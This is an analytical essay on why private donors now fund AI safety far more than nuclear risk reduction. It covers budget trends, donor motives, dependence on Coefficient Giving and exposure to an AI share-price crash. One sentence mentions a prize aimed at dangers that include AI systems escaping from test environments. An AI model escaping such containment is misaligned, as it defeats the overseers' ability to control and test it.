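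An AI catastrophe should rank high on unfamiliarity, because it has never happened and experts disagree about how it would. How high it ranks on dread is less certain. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies Slovic's approach to the risks and benefits of AI in general, rather than to catastrophe in particular. *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings.

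If dread attracts money, nuclear risk should keep its funding, but if unfamiliarity attracts it, AI should gain funding and nuclear risk should lose it. Government budgets fit the first prediction and private giving fits the second, but this is weak support for either theory. Slovic's surveys measured how risky an activity seemed and how strictly people wanted it regulated, not what they would pay to make it safer. Correlations between ratings also can't show that an activity's traits cause people to fear it. The average person's feelings may also matter little in a field where one couple provides more than half of the money.

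### What the yearly changes look like

The table gives yearly changes in the nonproliferation account after inflation, in percent, for the consecutive years in the budget figures discussed earlier.

| Fiscal years | Account total | Core programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2008 | −12 | +13 |
| 2018 to 2019 | −7 | −1 |
| 2019 to 2020 | +11 | +4 |
| 2023 to 2024 | +1 | −3 |
| 2024 to 2025 | −10 | −11 |
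| 2025 to 2026 | −4 | 0 |
| 2026 to 2027 (request) | −2 | −12 |

Five of the six changes that Congress enacted in the core programs are within the range where Baumgartner found most federal budget changes, and none of the six is a jump. The kurtosis is 2.6 for the six changes and 2.4 for the account total, both slightly below the bell curve's value of 3.

These values mean very little. With six data points, kurtosis cannot exceed 4.2 even if one change is enormous. Jones and colleagues combined dozens of spending categories because figures for a single policy do not cover enough years. The table also omits changes from the years just after September 2001 and from Obama's four-year effort, when a jump was most likely. Workman and Thomas (2024) also describe a debate over whether to use L-kurtosis, a variant less sensitive to extreme values, or to fit a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with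 adjustable tails.

Budgets for single programs have changed much more. The nearly flat FY2027 request would cut Global Material Security by about a quarter and raise counterterrorism by slightly more. The Pentagon's cooperative threat reduction budget fell by more than a quarter in FY2015, and its spending on biological threats tripled between FY2002 and FY2004. Baumgartner and Jones predict such swings for small programs, though part of the difference is arithmetic. When one program gains what another loses, the total stays the same regardless of where attention goes.

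The creation of Nunn-Lugar in 1991 seems to fit their theory best. The Senate changed its position within two weeks, and the program survived long after the emergency. But the danger had also changed suddenly, because a nuclear-armed state was breaking up. Sudden dangers and sudden shifts of attention produce the same kind of jump in a budget, so the jump alone can't show which one caused it. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that tracing the exact causes of every budget change may be impossible. They also cite research that found domestic politics had influenced US defense spending more than the end of the Soviet Union did, so it can be quite wrong to assume that the danger was the cause.

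There are even fewer usable figures for private nuclear giving. The Peace and Security Funding Index has totals for only three years. The total rose by 61 percent from 2013 to 2017, or about 13 percent a year, then fell by 23 percent from 2017 to 2018, the only year-on-year change the index can show. The map figures that Manifold quoted give five yearly changes, from +59 to −41 percent, but they appear to include government grants, and the last years are incomplete. Neither series shows a reliable pattern over time, but the rise to 2017 doesn't fit the novelty explanation well, because nuclear weapons were by then more than 70 years old.

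The pattern is clearer in MacArthur's own giving, which continued at a similar average rate for more than three decades and then stopped after one last round. The foundation's board can act in a single meeting, so this abrupt change after a long period of stability counts somewhat against the claim that easier decisions lead to smoother change. However, Jones and colleagues also expect delay when people do not realize they have a decision to make, and a foundation can renew a program for years for that reason.

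MacArthur's stated reason for withdrawing, that its goals were out of reach in the time available, resembles Downs's third stage, in which people discover how hard a solution would be. Its support had not gradually declined as the issue became familiar, and the money does not seem to have gone to a newer danger, as Downs's fourth stage would suggest.

### Why government budgets outlast attention

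Downs's account is consistent with a nonproliferation budget that survives public indifference. The programs that Congress created in the 1990s now have laboratories, contractors and foreign partners, and each year's budget starts from the last one. The core programs' FY2023 budget of $2.17 billion was almost exactly the same as their budget 16 years earlier after adjusting for inflation, although the later figure includes some plutonium work. A theory based only on novelty cannot explain why the funding lasted.

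If Congress gives a program the same sum each year, inflation shrinks its buying power without any vote to cut it. The core programs had 24 percent less buying power in FY2026 than in FY2008. This does not necessarily show fading interest, because much of the decline before FY2018 came from two temporary items, and buying power then rose until FY2023. Peters and Hogwood warn more generally that budgets are a poor measure of political attention, because they often change, or stay the same, without anyone making a deliberate choice.

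Within a few years, Britain, the United States, the EU and Singapore have all set up or designated bodies to deal with advanced AI. By Peters and Hogwood's organizational measure, this is a burst of attention to a new problem. So novelty may have influenced governments after all, but it has led to new offices more readily than to large budgets.

New descriptions of an old danger have also not always raised total funding. Nunn-Lugar's purpose widened from dealing with the Soviet collapse to countering terrorism and disease outbreaks, yet its authorized funding, adjusted for inflation, was lower in FY2011 than in FY2000. The new purposes did help justify continued spending, and they moved money between projects.

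### Attention without money after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion is a good test because it made an old danger prominent again. In the 2022 poll that Fuhrmann and Toma cited, most Americans were concerned about a Russian nuclear attack, and the fear lasted. The table shows the percentage of Americans who were afraid or very afraid of three things, from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11* (2025).

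| Fear | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia using nuclear weapons | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| North Korea using nuclear weapons | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8 | 49.2 |

Both surveys were taken after the invasion, so they show that many people were still afraid but not how much of that fear came from the war. The AI question was about jobs, so it is a poor measure of fear of a catastrophe. Attention to war was already declining by 2025. Six of the ten most common fears were about war in 2024, but only two were in 2025, according to Chapman University's *Key Findings Survey of America Fears 2025* (2025).

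Congress responded to the invasion with small supplements for NNSA. Private funding fell as MacArthur completed its exit, and a consortium formed later replaced only part of the loss.

In 2025 more Americans feared a Russian nuclear attack than feared losing jobs to AI, yet private donors gave far more to AI safety than to reducing nuclear risk. The dread that ordinary people report therefore does not explain private giving.

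Supporters of the novelty explanation could reply that the invasion revived an old danger, so they would not expect it to bring new money. But if novelty works by attracting public attention, which then attracts money, the attention that came with the war should have had some effect on donors. Supporters would then have to argue that donors themselves care about novelty, whatever the public is worried about.

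### Why AI safety drew so little money while it was new

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, entered AI safety in 2015, but its grants in the field stayed modest for years. The largest increases came in 2025 and 2026, when the risk was no longer new to anyone in the field.

One answer is that a danger counts as new when the public discovers it. In Downs's terms, AI risk spent years in the first stage, with a few experts alarmed and most people unaware. This answer is reasonable if something other than the funding itself determines the date of discovery. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious choice, since it brought capable AI to a mass audience.

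With that date, the timing fits better but not perfectly. Most of the growth in AI safety funding came after 2022, but the field's main donor had already been giving for seven years, so public attention can at most have encouraged it to give more. The steepest rise came in the fourth year after ChatGPT's release, which is not necessarily late by Downs's theory, because he said the stages could vary in length. This makes his theory hard to disprove with funding data, since almost any rise and fall can fit it.

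Slovic's work raises another difficulty. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* notes that earlier research has consistently found that people tend to see technologies they find useful as safer. If so, AI should have seemed less dangerous to the public as it became more useful, yet safety funding rose faster than ever. The donors may differ from the public, or they may have seen AI's growing abilities as evidence of danger.

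AI risk became prominent as AI systems improved, so the growth in giving fits equally well with donors following public attention or following capability. The two kinds of donor would behave differently only if public interest in AI fell while the models kept improving.

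## Other explanations for why private donors now give more to AI risk

Donors may prefer AI safety for reasons other than its novelty. Nuclear work may already get enough government money, or grants may do little to change what nuclear states do. AI may seem more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. People who made their fortunes in technology may favor problems they know. A young field may also offer more ways to spend large sums.

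The MacArthur Foundation's exit explains little of the gap. If it were still giving $17.5 million a year, private donors would be committing about 27 times as much to AI safety as to nuclear risk reduction, instead of 43 times. MacArthur's money did not move to AI safety either. The foundation decided to leave at the end of 2020, and the largest increases in AI giving came in 2025 and 2026. Nuclear groups were losing out to other causes well before those increases. In *You Never Give Me Your Money*, Callahan (2018) described foundations rushing to fund abortion access, civil liberties, climate and immigrant rights after the 2016 election while they neglected peace groups.

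AI may still have kept nuclear funding low in a weaker sense, because the donors who now give a billion dollars to AI risk could easily have replaced MacArthur's grants. But these donors never gave much to nuclear work, so the main question is why they chose AI.

### Government money and neglected problems

Coefficient Giving chose to support biosecurity, which is work against pandemics and biological weapons, even though governments also fund it. This suggests that government spending doesn't necessarily put donors off. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014), written when Coefficient Giving was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared causes by their importance, their crowdedness (how much others already do about them) and their tractability (how far extra money can help). The table adds a figure for nuclear nonproliferation from GiveWell's 2015 review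 of nuclear policy.

| Risk | Government money per year | Philanthropic money per year | Berger's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | About $5 billion (US, 2012) | Single-digit millions at most | First |
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Most of about $10 million worldwide | Single-digit millions at most | Second |
| AI | No figure | Single-digit millions at most | Third |
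| Nuclear weapons | About $1.9 billion for nonproliferation (US) | Tens of millions | Not a leading candidate |

Biosecurity ranked first although the US government spent more than twice as much on it as on nuclear nonproliferation. Funding from other foundations counted against nuclear weapons as a cause. Berger argued that governments and philanthropists have different incentives, and that a small private sum might influence a much larger public one. Open Philanthropy (2015) again ranked biosecurity first and treated the large public budget as an opportunity. The same reasoning could have supported nuclear grants, since Nunn-Lugar is a well-known example of private money influencing public spending.

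Ruhl (2023) argues in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors, that private money can pay for independent analysis that challenges official nuclear policy and helps direct government budgets. James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University, who reviewed the guide, wrote that philanthropy could challenge "unimaginative, even wrongheaded and dangerous, government policies". Gary Samore of Harvard had told GiveWell that the US government spent very little on developing nuclear policy or educating specialists. Some defense agencies fund outside research, and defense contractors support think tanks, but both have little reason to pay for criticism of their own plans or products.

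Whether government money counts makes a large difference. A common simplification is that each doubling of spending on a problem buys about the same amount of progress, which means that:

value of an extra dollar = a constant for the problem ÷ money already spent on it

States spend roughly $2.7 billion on nuclear risk reduction, and private donors spend $30 million. An extra dollar for nuclear risk therefore looks about 90 times less valuable when state spending is counted than when only private spending is. Counting government spending barely changes the estimate for AI, because government institutes add so little to the total. Nuclear risk gets about twice as much total funding as AI risk, although AI risk gets 43 times as much from private donors.

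So if donors count only private money, as Berger mostly did, neglectedness was a good reason to choose AI over nuclear weapons in 2014 but is a poor one now. Coefficient Giving says it has tried to spend so that the last dollar does about as much good in every cause. By that standard, it would need to believe AI work has some other large advantage.

### Whether grants can change anything

In 2015 GiveWell doubted that more grants would do much to reduce nuclear arsenals. US and Russian stockpiles had been shrinking since the Cold War, so progress might continue without new donors. People GiveWell interviewed saw few opportunities for further US-Russian cuts, and some saw little room for more private work to prevent war between India and Pakistan. Governments were already working to secure nuclear material. GiveWell found larger gaps in policy work outside the United States, but thought an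 American donor would struggle to choose and supervise grants there.

MacArthur later reached a similarly discouraging view of its own nuclear goals. Ruhl sees a deeper problem in experts' disagreement about whether even basic policies would help, such as a country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A donor could therefore pay for a successful campaign that made war more likely.

Krepon replied that foundation-funded nuclear specialists had achieved more, with less money, than people working on any comparably hard problem. This is a grantee's judgment and is hard to check. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative gave GiveWell a more specific example. She said her organization had helped Serbia return poorly secured nuclear material to Russia, and that this led to the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which spent billions of dollars on similar projects. Longview Philanthropy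 is also more hopeful than GiveWell was. It argues that a small circle of officials and advisers shapes nuclear policy, and that research, unofficial talks and training can reach them.

One of GiveWell's reasons also no longer holds. New START has lapsed, and Longview reports that no successor is under negotiation, so donors cannot assume that arsenals will keep shrinking. Coefficient still has not made nuclear risk a major cause.

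Nuclear security's low tractability can't explain why donors first chose AI, because AI safety looked no easier. Berger expected catastrophic risks as a group to score poorly on tractability, since a donor would have trouble knowing whether a grant had reduced the danger. Coefficient Giving recalls that its early AI grants felt "highly speculative".

Tractability explains the later surge better. According to Coefficient Giving, by early 2025 more capable models had made AI safety experiments more useful, and the field mainly lacked money and people, no longer promising research approaches. Its grants for technical safety research grew about 3.4-fold, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, while its total AI giving roughly doubled. Coefficient wrote this account after the increase, but the faster growth of technical grants supports it.

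### Concern about extinction

Donors who care most about preventing extinction have a reason to fund work on AI risk, because forecasters consider AI several times more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Ruhl gives three arguments that some people would survive even a very large nuclear war. Remaining supplies might last long enough for survivors to restart food production and industry. The population might fall only until the remaining resources could support it. Extinction would also require many groups in separate places to all die out.

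In reply, Ruhl draws on the work of Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so nobody knows whether survivors could rebuild one, especially after earlier generations had used up the most accessible fossil fuels. They might also rebuild under a lasting totalitarian government. Donors who count only extinction would miss both outcomes, although AI could also cause permanent harm short of extinction.

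Coefficient seems to have originally passed over nuclear weapons because the field was more crowded, not because it considered the risk less severe. Berger considered biosecurity, geoengineering and AI more capable of extreme harm than every other risk studied except nuclear weapons.

Concern about extreme outcomes influenced which nuclear projects Coefficient and Good Ventures supported. Good Ventures gave Rutgers University nearly $3 million in 2017 and another $3 million in 2020 for research on the effects of nuclear war, including those on the climate. Coefficient gave Penn State about $3.1 million over four years to study how people could produce food after a global catastrophe. This research examines whether humanity could survive a nuclear war, which most government nonproliferation programs do not cover.

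### Limiting a nuclear war after it starts

Founders Pledge argues that donors have also neglected work on limiting a nuclear war once someone has used a weapon. Specialists call this work "right of boom" because it comes after the first explosion on a timeline. It includes keeping a small war from growing, helping the two sides agree to stop, and feeding survivors. Disarmament, nonproliferation and most peace campaigning come before the explosion, or "left of boom".

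The argument starts from the claim that large wars do disproportionate damage. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of bombs, 100 similar bombs would kill 7 million to 14 million. Ruhl cites a 2022 study estimating that such a war between India and Pakistan would kill 27 million people directly and more than 250 million through starvation in a nuclear winter. That total is at least 20 times the proportional estimate.

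Ruhl notes that even if the starvation estimate were double the true number, more than 100 million people would starve. But the results of climate models differ by much more than a factor of two, and some show very limited cooling, mostly near the poles. Even without an exact figure, it is plausible that larger wars are disproportionately worse, because they are also more likely to destroy the trade and infrastructure that survivors need.

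Founders Pledge advises donors to fund a mix of projects, including some that would help if prevention failed, because nobody can show which methods of prevention work best. It searched grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index and other records and found that at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy went to projects for the period after the first use of nuclear weapons. It counted many doubtful cases, so the true share may be lower.

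Neglect justifies more money only if donors have avoided the subject for bad reasons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Founders Pledge that the subject makes both political sides uncomfortable. People on the left worry that showing a nuclear war can stay limited would help justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove, the film character who plans for life after a nuclear war. If this discomfort explains the neglect, an extra dollar might do up to 30 times as much good on this subject as elsewhere in the nuclear field, all else equal.

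All else may be far from equal, because once a war starts, a few leaders make the decisions under extreme pressure, and outside research may no longer reach them. Planning for a limited war could also make one seem easier to win and so more tempting to start. Founders Pledge replies that accidents can start a war whatever donors do, and that research could help show whether such planning is dangerous. The US military already plans for the period after the first use of nuclear weapons, but its planners focus on winning the war rather than limiting the harm to everyone.

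The 30-to-1 ratio also leaves out what governments would spend after a nuclear attack. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and governments would spend $1 trillion on relief and recovery afterward. Their expected spending is then $1 billion a year, about 33 times all current private nuclear giving. That money would come too late for research that takes years, so counting it weakens the case for funding recovery more than the case for studying escalation in advance.

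Donors may already be correcting the imbalance. Judging by Carnegie Corporation of New York's published project titles, two of the twelve awards in the nuclear consortium's first round clearly concern what happens after first use. One gives New America, a Washington think tank, $650,000 to study whether deterrence can be restored after it fails, and the other funds a University of Wisconsin–Madison project to model the effects of nuclear war. Together they make up 21 percent of the round's money. Founders Pledge helped found the consortium, so its argument may have had some influence.

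### Where the donors' money came from

Major AI safety donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn made their fortunes in technology, while Andrew Carnegie made his in steel and John MacArthur in insurance. Technology donors may understand AI better, know more people who work on it, and find warnings about it easier to believe.

But technology fortunes have also funded nuclear work. According to GiveWell, the Hewlett Foundation, whose money comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, was giving about $4 million a year to nuclear security around 2012. It later closed the program. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, financed by eBay's first president, gave $1 million to $2 million a year. Founders Pledge's members are also technology entrepreneurs.

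Coefficient's history is also evidence against a simple link between Moskovitz's career and its AI funding. In 2014 Berger ranked AI behind biosecurity and geoengineering and expected to give it less money than either. Most academic AI researchers at the time did not see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. His colleague Holden Karnofsky found the cause more promising because the stakes were so large, even if the chance of achieving anything was low.

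A donor's advisers may influence which causes the donor funds more than the industry that made the donor rich. Berger acknowledged that Coefficient had chosen some causes to investigate because someone in its network had suggested an idea. Most of the people Coefficient found who compared a broad range of catastrophic risks had links to effective altruism, as did Coefficient itself. The influence of advisers would help explain why a Facebook fortune funds work on pandemics as well as AI.

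Longview advises wealthy donors on their giving. According to the profile *Longview Philanthropy*, its core priority is the safe handling of emerging technology, and most of its grants go to AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy. It began 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones, a much more even split than in private giving overall. Its advisers seem to see more promise in nuclear work than most private donors do, although the staffing split may also reflect AI grants needing fewer staff per dollar.

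### Room to spend large sums

AI safety offered few good ways to spend large sums when its main donor, Open Philanthropy, entered the field. In 2015, Open Philanthropy called the field "relatively thin" and was unsure what would be left to fund after Elon Musk committed $10 million. Nuclear policy then had established research centers, advocacy groups and university programs, so donors would have chosen it if they had simply gone where organizations were ready for their money.

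It would now be easier to spend a billion dollars a year well on AI safety than on nuclear policy work. AI safety researchers need expensive computing, and their employers compete with AI companies for staff. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to request larger budgets for computing and staff. Nuclear policy groups spend mostly on salaries, travel and meetings.

That doesn't explain why private nuclear funding is only $30 million. If donors had funded all $68 million of the promising proposals from the consortium's first round in one year, private nuclear giving would have roughly tripled to about $93 million, one-fourteenth of what donors are committing to AI. Nuclear work could therefore use far more money than it gets, but probably not as much as AI safety gets.

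### What the growth in biosecurity funding adds

According to Coefficient Giving, its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. Its AI grants grew at a similar rate, so much of the recent growth probably has causes common to both fields.

AI progress is one reason for increased giving to both AI safety and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster on AI partly because it now expects very powerful systems sooner, and such systems could also make biological weapons easier to design. Pandemics are an old danger, but Coefficient's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals emphasized new ones, such as mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) and viruses engineered with AI tools. Much of the new biosecurity money may therefore be for threats that barely existed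 a decade ago, so biosecurity is a weak test of whether donors avoid old risks.

Another shared cause is the donor's budget. Coefficient Giving reported in March 2026 that Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Coefficient is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, neither of which is a catastrophic risk, so its AI funding would probably have grown somewhat even if its view of AI had stayed the same.

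The evidence is strong enough to reject two explanations. AI funding did not drive MacArthur out of the nuclear field, and large government budgets alone did not deter Coefficient, which put biosecurity first. A lack of other private donors helps explain why Coefficient initially chose AI over nuclear weapons, but not why AI still receives so much more today.

Better AI models made safety research more tractable and gave researchers more ways to spend money at the same time, so either change could explain the surge in giving in 2025 and 2026. Concern about extinction is also hard to distinguish from the influence of effective altruism, because many of the people worried about extinction are involved in that movement. A better test would be to look at donors who worry about extinction but have no ties to effective altruism, and at technology donors with no particular interest in extinction.

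## Whether AI safety funding will fade as nuclear funding did

AI safety depends even more on one funder than the nuclear field did on MacArthur. If Coefficient Giving stopped its grants, the field would lose between half and four-fifths of its private money. Over the next few years, however, the total is more likely to rise than fall because of new fortunes from AI company shares.

### The argument from the nuclear case

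Privately funded work on nuclear security grew during the alarm of the early 1980s and came to rely on two foundations. The foundations could rarely tell whether a grant had made war less likely, and MacArthur's board was free to stop funding the field. AI safety has also grown during a period of alarm, and a few donors provide most of its money. Its results are just as hard to measure, and Moskovitz and Tuna can stop giving once they have paid the grants they promised. On this view, they will eventually become discouraged, as people do in the third and fourth of Downs's stages, or choose another cause.

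Good work by grantees may not keep funders from leaving. The MacArthur Foundation credits its grantees with a significant effect on nuclear risk but closed the program. Some foundations plan from the start to leave. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes a program that Hewlett began in 2008 as a temporary effort, extended in 2011 and ended in 2014.

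The decline in nuclear funding is weak evidence that AI safety funding will fade soon. MacArthur funded nuclear work for 38 years, most of them after the Cold War. Coefficient Giving made its first AI safety grants in 2015, so it has funded AI safety for about as long as MacArthur had funded nuclear work by 1995.

### If the largest funder left

The table subtracts the largest funder's contribution from each field's yearly total, in millions of dollars. The AI totals are Manifund's sums and the lower count for 2026. The nuclear total is the average of the three totals published by the Peace and Security Funding Index.

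| | Total | Largest funder | Remainder | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2025 | 566 | 409 | 157 | 72% |
| AI safety, 2026 | 1,852 | 1,000 | 852 | 54% |
| AI safety, 2026, lower count | 1,270 | 1,000 | 270 | 79% |
| Nuclear, before MacArthur left | 38 | 17.5 | 21 | about 45% |

The AI field would lose a larger share in every case. The lower count is the most realistic for 2026, because much of the $852 million in the row above it is only planned. If Moskovitz also stopped giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons, the loss would be slightly larger, and about $240 million would remain.

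That is still eight times what private donors give to nuclear risk reduction. It is also about what Coefficient, SFF and Longview together gave in 2024, when Longview probably gave less than $30 million, according to Manifund. But organizations that had hired staff on 2026 budgets would have to lay off many people to return to 2024 budgets.

The damage would also depend on how much warning grantees had. MacArthur gave its grantees notice and a final round worth 1.7 years of its usual grants. A similar final round from Coefficient would cost about $1.7 billion. The FTX Future Fund's grantees got neither when FTX collapsed.

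Whether funding fades also depends on how easily grantees can find other donors. Many of MacArthur's nuclear grantees had few other funders, according to Toma and Inside Philanthropy. AI safety has richer potential donors. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged shares worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Less than 1 percent of that would replace Coefficient's AI grants for a year, if the co-founders wanted to fund the same work and could sell the shares in time.

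### If AI share prices fell by half

Many of the field's donors could lose money at the same time because they invested in the same company, Anthropic. It announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large investment round and that Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, had taken part. Macroscopic and the other three investors' organizations (SFF, Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences) account for $1,095 million, or 86 percent, of the lower count for 2026.

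If donors cut their giving in proportion to their wealth, the loss is:

lost giving = yearly giving × share of wealth in AI companies × fall in share prices

If these four funders' donors held all their wealth in AI companies and share prices fell by half, their giving would fall by $548 million, or 43 percent of the field's total. The nuclear field lost almost the same proportion when MacArthur left. If the donors held only half their wealth in AI companies, the loss would be $274 million, or 22 percent.

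The lower estimate is probably closer. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. But they made their fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is now a major AI developer. Foundations can also draw on savings to keep their grants steady for a year or two.

A crash would do more damage to the funding the field expects. At the rates in Chuzeville's model, the founders' $112 billion would provide about $5.3 billion a year for AI safety from 2028. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which would provide another $1.9 billion a year. If a crash halved both, they would still provide about $3.6 billion a year, two to three times the commitments for 2026. Funding could therefore grow even after a severe crash, but only if donors started giving on the scale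 the model assumes. Many would probably wait for prices to recover.

Crashes of this size are not rare. Todd's *AI stocks could crash* points out that Nvidia's shares fell 60 percent in 2022. It estimates, from market prices when it was written, that the shares had about a 15 percent chance of falling by more than half within a year. If those odds held for three years, the chance of such a fall in at least one of them would be 39 percent. This is a rough guide, since the estimate covers one volatile company at an earlier date.

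*Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) reports that shares in AI hardware and chip companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026. Lewars, who advises large donors, urges them to sell some of their AI shares because a crash would reduce most of the effective altruism movement's funding at once, just when each remaining dollar was worth most. Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April, but so many chose not to that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Those who kept their shares gained that time, as the company's value continued to rise.

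Whether a crash would leave AI safety short of money depends partly on its cause. If shares fell because AI was improving more slowly than investors expected, the danger would probably be further away and the field could manage with less. Todd calls this a partial offset, but warns that a crash could also make advocates look alarmist and AI policy seem less urgent. If shares fell because of a recession or higher interest rates, AI might keep improving while safety budgets shrank, as The Next Web warns. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues more hopefully that companies short of money would be less able to resist new restrictions. That would help campaigners more than researchers, who would still need funding.

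### Why AI funding may follow a different course

Each new generation of AI models may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, whereas a warhead from 1985 poses much the same danger today. If donors respond to novelty, AI could hold their interest for longer than nuclear weapons did. But rapid change also makes results harder to measure. Lewars describes a trial of a mental health program that researchers could not complete because the AI model it relied on was retired halfway through data collection. Safety research on a particular model can go out of date in the same way.

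AI incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in also renew attention more often than nuclear incidents do. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between AI companies, to address dangers including AI systems escaping from test environments. Attention alone may not sustain funding, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the nuclear field very little private money. Frequent incidents that cause little harm could also lead people to think the danger is manageable.

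Legal duties could make AI companies pay for safety work regardless of what donors do. Companies selling in Europe already need staff to comply with the EU AI Act. Such duties would make safety spending more stable, but they might also give donors a reason to leave. Companies would not replace donors entirely, because they are unlikely to pay for research critical of their own plans.

The largest difference may be how long the danger lasts. Nuclear war has been possible for 80 years, and the risk changes slowly, whereas many AI safety donors expect the next few years to decide how AI turns out. They might therefore spend quickly and then stop, either because researchers had found reliable ways to control AI or because a catastrophe had made further grants pointless. Funding would fall in both cases without donors losing interest. If those years pass with neither outcome, donors may conclude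 that the alarm was mistaken, much as MacArthur gave up when its deadlines looked unrealistic.

### Early signs of fading and of lasting support

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient now commits that much in about two weeks. The fund's managers left for reasons other than a lack of donors. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they had more valuable uses for their time, and that grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy projects created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. Other grantmakers had also begun to serve many of the same applicants.

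About three-quarters of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The rest, roughly $1 million, is a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund expects a large influx of new money and wants to start organizations that can use it. It will pay for nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI. None of its grants had appeared in the public database by 1 November.

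These changes matter more for small donors. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to the public, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot apply its favorable view of the old fund to the new one. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. With fewer recommended places for small donors to give, the field may depend even more on large donors.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is a better example of fading support. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Google and Microsoft together now spend that much on capital projects about every 15 minutes. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, there have been two rounds of grants, and the remaining money is reserved for narrow research projects. The forum has not announced a closure, but Manifund found no new grants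 in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. Some AI companies have since put money into other safety programs, such as the UK institute's Alignment Project, so they have not abandoned outside research.

The Navigation Fund's missing $20 million a year may never have been meant entirely for AI safety. A 2023 post announced that amount for AI safety, but EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* describes it as the total for several causes. The foundation's other interests include farm animals, criminal justice and climate change.

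Several new commitments will last for years, including the GTR fund's commitments and Coefficient's grant to Redwood. Coefficient also gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and Astralis aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027. These sums protect individual organizations for a while, but most of the larger grants will need renewing by about 2029, so they are weak evidence of how much funding there will be in the 2030s.

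Anthropic's plan to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund could last longer because the fund would hold assets rather than rely on yearly gifts. At the company's $1.5 trillion valuation in the offering, the stake would be worth $75 billion. But Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the plan needs stockholders' approval and that the company has not decided who will benefit. Anthropic expects to keep doing its AI safety research inside the company, so outside safety groups may get little from the fund.

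### What kept nuclear money flowing

After public attention moved on, government money for nuclear risk reduction continued because it had four supports that foundations lacked.

| Support for nuclear money | Equivalent for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Laws that created programs | The EU AI Act. A US bill to establish CAISI in law has passed a House committee. |
| A standing agency, NNSA | Small bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU and Singapore |
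| Laboratories with local political support | None of similar size |
| Compulsory treaty dues | None |

In the United States, the laboratories may matter most in sustaining nuclear funding. Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore employ thousands of people in New Mexico and California, so those states' members of Congress have reason to defend the laboratories' budgets. CAISI is so small that few members have a local reason to protect it.

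Government pays for so little AI safety work that losing a private donor would be far more serious than it was in the nuclear field. MacArthur's $17.5 million was less than 1 percent of the roughly $2.7 billion that states and private donors spend on nuclear risk reduction each year. Coefficient's $1 billion is about 73 percent of the equivalent AI total for 2026, excluding what companies spend on their own safety work.

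Donors could try to make the field less dependent on them by helping to win public funding, as Carnegie did when it paid for the research behind Nunn-Lugar. Anthropic's public benefit fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but it could still support research and expert briefings.

### Dates to watch

- By the end of December 2026, the Transformative AI Fund is due to publish its first report. Large new donations would suggest that its predecessor's closure was only a change of managers.
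- In spring 2027, many Anthropic employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares for the first time. Their first gifts will show how much they favor AI safety over global health or animal welfare.
- By 30 September 2027, when FY2027 ends, it will be clear whether Congress has given CAISI the $28.0 million requested and established it in law.
- In early 2028, Coefficient's total for 2027 should be known. A fall well below $1 billion while AI models were still improving would be the clearest sign of fading so far.
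- During 2028, Redwood's and BlueDot's large grants will come up for renewal, and Chuzeville's model expects private money for AI safety to reach several billion dollars a year.
- In March 2030, the UK institute's current funding plan ends. A larger budget after that would suggest that public support can outlast the first wave of concern.
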